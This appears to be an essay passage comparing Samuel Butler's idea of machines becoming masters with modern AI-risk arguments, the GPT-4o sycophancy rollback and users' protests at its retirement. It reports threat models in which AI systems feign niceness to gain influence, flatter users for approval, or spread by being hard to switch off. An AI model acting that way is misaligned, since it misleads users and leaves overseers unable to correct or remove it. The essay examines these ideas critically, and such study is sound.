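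Dyson illustrates this with experiments that the mathematician Nils Barricelli began in 1953 on an early computer in Princeton. Barricelli filled 512 cells of memory with random numbers, which he chose by drawing playing cards. His rules let a number copy itself only when different numbers were present. Over thousands of generations, groups of numbers formed that reproduced together, exchanged parts and repaired damage. Parasites also appeared. They copied themselves faster than the more complex groups, overwhelmed them and stopped evolution. Barricelli then changed the rules so that a parasite could reproduce only once per generation, which he thought might turn a dangerous parasite into a harmless or even useful partner.

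So selection can work on things that aren't alive, and it can favour parasites as well as partners. But nobody kept any of these numbers because they were useful, so the experiment is poor evidence about selection for usefulness. It is more interesting that Barricelli could deal with the parasites easily by changing one rule, since nobody has that kind of control over a market.

Dyson expects people and their machines to evolve together into a collective intelligence. The philosopher Peter Suber liked the idea but complained that Dyson leaves it "impressionistic". In *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, Suber describes this intelligence as more like a society of human minds than a rival to them, which is close to Butler's theory of machines as limbs. Dyson sounds less sure that people will benefit. In a passage that the reviewer Richard Mateosian quotes, he sides with nature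 against the machines but adds that "nature, I suspect, is on the side of the machines".

### Machines that only seem useful

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worries about goods that people can't measure as easily as a mill-owner can weigh the coal his engine burns. Training a machine to reduce reported crime is simpler than training it to prevent crime, because people can count the reports. If police forces keep whichever system lowers the count, they may end up with one that suppresses complaints. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expects people to notice such problems and correct the measures for a while, until the job becomes too complicated for them. People would be getting richer in the meantime, and they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

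The second half of Christiano's argument, unlike the points so far, requires a machine with aims. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that wanted influence would score well because that is a good way to get it. If developers then give more power to the systems that seem nice, pretending to be nice becomes the best strategy for a system that wants influence. Christiano expects such systems to start by making money for their owners and giving sensible advice, and to change their behaviour only when society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once.

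This combines Butler's long period of good service with the sudden ending that Bostrom feared. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He also gives a reason for hope. Training changes a system gradually, so the system might settle on doing roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to gain anything by pretending.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) of the Center for AI Safety argues directly from Darwin. He thinks AI systems easily meet the conditions for natural selection. Being useful helps an AI spread, but so does appearing useful or being hard to switch off. He imagines two AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other closely tied to its owner's daily work. People are much more likely to deactivate the first.

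In Butler's treatise, people choose machines for other reasons and come to depend on them as a side effect, whereas in Hendrycks's example selection favours dependence itself. After enough rounds of selection, the surviving AIs would be the ones that people find hard to remove, even if nobody wanted this and no AI planned it.

Hendrycks's conclusion that selection favours "selfish" AIs is weaker than it sounds. He calls an AI selfish if it spreads at other people's expense, regardless of intent. One of his examples is an AI that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless, and a power loom would be selfish by that standard too. He also says that car designs evolve by selection but are not agents, meaning things that can act flexibly on their own, and he doesn't count them as a danger. He would presumably consider the vapour-engine just as harmless, whereas the treatise author thinks a country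 can lose control to engines that are not agents.

### When nobody needs people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies and governments serve people at all. They think voting and shopping are part of the reason, but a less visible and more important part is that these systems need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did most of the work, that need would fade, and so would much of the reason to keep people content.

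Suppose a government taxes wages and profits at the same rate, and wages are 60% of national income. Workers then supply 60% of its revenue. If wages fall to 10% of national income and the total stays the same, the government collects as much as before, but workers supply only 10% of it. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with states that get their money from oil, which tend to be less attentive to their citizens.

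The treatise author explains how people come to need machines, while Kulveit and colleagues explain what could happen once the institutions that run the machines stop needing people. Kulveit and colleagues also answer the objection that people would notice and stop this. For example, a government could support people who had lost their wages, but those people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them.

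But an institution that doesn't need people may still look after them. Most governments support some citizens who will never pay much tax, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Norway is weak evidence, though, because it was already a democracy and its people still work and pay taxes. No country has yet been able to do without its people's work, so we don't know how one would treat them if it could.

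A later paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), turns the argument into a chain of events in which employers adopt AI widely, people lose paid work, and eventually they can't afford to live. No single system causes this, so much of the prevention would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues' account relies heavily on this assumption, because in it people keep their influence as long as machines can't do most of the work. Butler's argument relies on it less, since his country would have come to depend on steam even if engines had stopped improving.

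| | Who does the selecting | How people lose control | Cites Butler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson | Nature, working on people and machines together | They become parts of a larger intelligence | Yes |
| Christiano | Mostly developers, through training | Machines do well on measures that have come apart from what people want | No |
| Hendrycks | Competing firms and armies, and later the AIs | Deceptive and hard-to-remove AIs spread best | No |
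| Kulveit and colleagues | Firms, consumers and governments | Institutions stop needing people | No |

Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano and Hendrycks, so the three works are connected, and their line of argument seems to have begun without drawing on Butler, though Christiano says that none of his concerns is new. Hendrycks gives the example of a clothing company that insists on manual looms and loses to its competitors, which is very close to Butler's argument about struggle by proxy.

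### Tame dogs

Dogs show that being chosen by people does not by itself lead to mastery. People have decided which dogs breed for thousands of years, and dogs have become tamer without gaining any power over their breeders. The result depends on what people choose for. Dog breeders cared a great deal about tameness, and they could tell when they had failed because people notice when a dog bites.

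Tameness also made dogs more useful, since a sheepdog that ignores its master is little use for herding. The same is partly true of AI, because few people want an assistant that disregards instructions. But while an obedient dog didn't put a shepherd at a disadvantage to his neighbours, firms may have to choose between control and speed. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to companies that let AI make more of the decisions.

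Hendrycks goes further and doubts that the distinction between artificial and natural selection is much use here. A firm picks whatever keeps it competitive, so he thinks we can describe nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. This seems too strong, given his own example of good regulation. He says deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years under a regulator that must approve new aircraft. Competition among airlines still determined which aircraft spread, but only from those that people at the regulator had approved.

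### Choosing for safety

Aviation has the advantage that nobody can miss a crash. Buyers who want safe machines have more trouble with faults that don't show. Suppose there are 100 designs on sale. Eighty are sound, 15 have a fault that a good test can reveal, and 5 have a fault that appears only after years of use. Buyers test all of them and catch 90% of the visible faults:

| | Before testing | After testing |
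|---|---|---|
| Sound designs | 80 | 80 |
| Visible faults | 15 | 1.5 |
| Hidden faults | 5 | 5 |
| Share of designs with a fault | 20% | 7.5% |
| Hidden faults as a share of all faults | 25% | 77% |

The testing is worthwhile because it removes most of the faulty designs. But most of the faults that remain are hidden, and buyers who have seen few failures may trust their machines too much. The calculation also holds the hidden faults constant, whereas Christiano argues that they would increase because some systems would be good at passing the test.

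In April 2025 a fault of this kind got through the tests at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It released an update to its GPT-4o model that made the model flatter people and encourage their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding good answers, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

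The model then passed most of its tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update because of the users' approval. The company finished the release on a Friday, could see by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began to withdraw it on Monday. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

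The GPT-4o episode supports Christiano and Hendrycks on one point: choosing what people approve of can favour a machine that pleases them over one that helps them. Most of this selection happened during OpenAI's training, where users' ratings were one influence among several, rather than through customers choosing between rival products. The episode isn't evidence that GPT-4o wanted anything. The fault lasted only a few days because a great many people saw it at once, and a subtler one might have lasted much longer.

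Machines do some of the selecting too. Developers often have one model grade another's answers during training, and AI now does part of the research that leads to new models. Christiano expects this to become unavoidable because people will not be able to check systems more sophisticated than themselves. The checkers would then be under the same pressure to look good as the systems they check. At OpenAI in April 2025, people still made the decision to release the model, overruling the testers who turned out to be right.

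### Wanting nothing

Another objection is that a machine can't become a master if it has no interests to advance. This works well against Christiano's second argument, which depends on systems that seek influence. It doesn't work against Hendrycks's example of the two AIs, because the AI that is harder to remove survives whether or not it cares about surviving.

In 2023 Hendrycks predicted that people would form emotional bonds with charming AIs and be outraged at suggestions to destroy them. He counted this as selfish behaviour by the AI, whether or not it felt anything. Something similar happened with GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the old model, some preferred its warmer manner, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

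In this case users did the selecting, and their attachment to GPT-4o kept it in service for about six months after OpenAI first tried to retire it. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite more protests. The delay fell far short of giving the model power over anybody, and OpenAI controlled its availability throughout.

It is also unclear how much of the attachment the chatbot causes. In a four-week experiment that Cathy Fang and colleagues published in 2025, nearly a thousand people used ChatGPT every day. The heaviest users reported more loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot. But the participants chose how much time to spend on it, so perhaps lonely people used it more.

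If machines want nothing, "master" is partly a figure of speech. Nobody gives orders, and people do what the machines require because they would lose too much by stopping. The treatise author's argument about steam depends only on people being in this position.

### Dependence and rule

Dependence can take away some of people's freedom to change their minds, even though, as the case of wheat shows, it doesn't make a master by itself. A 2025 medical study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues gives an idea of how quickly this might happen. It compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres started using an AI system to spot growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

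The likely explanation is that experienced doctors had got used to the help and become less watchful without it. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If this explanation is right, a hospital that gave up the system would for a time do worse than if it had never bought it. The treatise makes the same claim about steam, except that giving up steam would lead to famine rather than missed growths. Doctors could probably regain the skill with practice, though, and nobody would say the AI was in charge of the hospital.

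Dependence starts to look like rule when somebody can use it to make demands. In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, published a report on American firms that use Chinese AI, announcing it under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The models are open-weight, so anyone can download and adapt them. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash were using them for work like customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen say companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and competitive with American ones, which is selection by use in almost the form Butler described.

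Smalley reports a warning that Chinese AI models would take several years and billions of dollars to remove. In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), those figures refer to earlier Chinese technology, such as Huawei's telecoms equipment. The chairmen fear that AI will follow the same pattern, and they think copies will be hard to trace because firms can rename a model and build it into other products. But they say replacing AI models "can take months of work". That would be expensive for a firm, but it is hardly a loss of control over machines.

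The chairmen are worried about who controls the supply. They say that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A firm that has downloaded a model can keep running it, so in one way it is safer than the people who lost GPT-4o overnight, but it may still need the next version. In both cases the demands come from people who own or control the models, as the weaver's come from the man who owns the loom. The chairmen also want Congress to act against Chinese AI, so they have a reason to make the dependence sound serious.

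### Agreeing to stop

If competition forces people to adopt machines they would rather not have, they could agree to stop competing. Hendrycks thinks this is possible, and cites the treaties that limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Christiano is less hopeful. He expects some countries to slow down and quickly fall behind the rest in wealth and military strength. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more valuable a technology is, the more people gain by breaking an agreement to limit it, so they think limits on AI would mostly give people more time.

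Countries have still given up useful technologies. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out the gases that most refrigerators relied on because these were destroying the ozone layer. The United States is also removing Huawei's equipment from its telephone networks, though slowly. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Congress eventually had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. Butler's treatise author would recognise both the delay and the rising cost of replacement.

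But Americans replaced one company's equipment with another's, and people kept their refrigerators when the gases changed. The people who lost GPT-4o were offered GPT-5. In each case, people gave up a particular machine because another could do the same job. These cases are good evidence that people can get rid of a bad machine they rely on, but much weaker evidence about whether they could give up a whole kind of machine, as the treatise author asked the Erewhonians to do.
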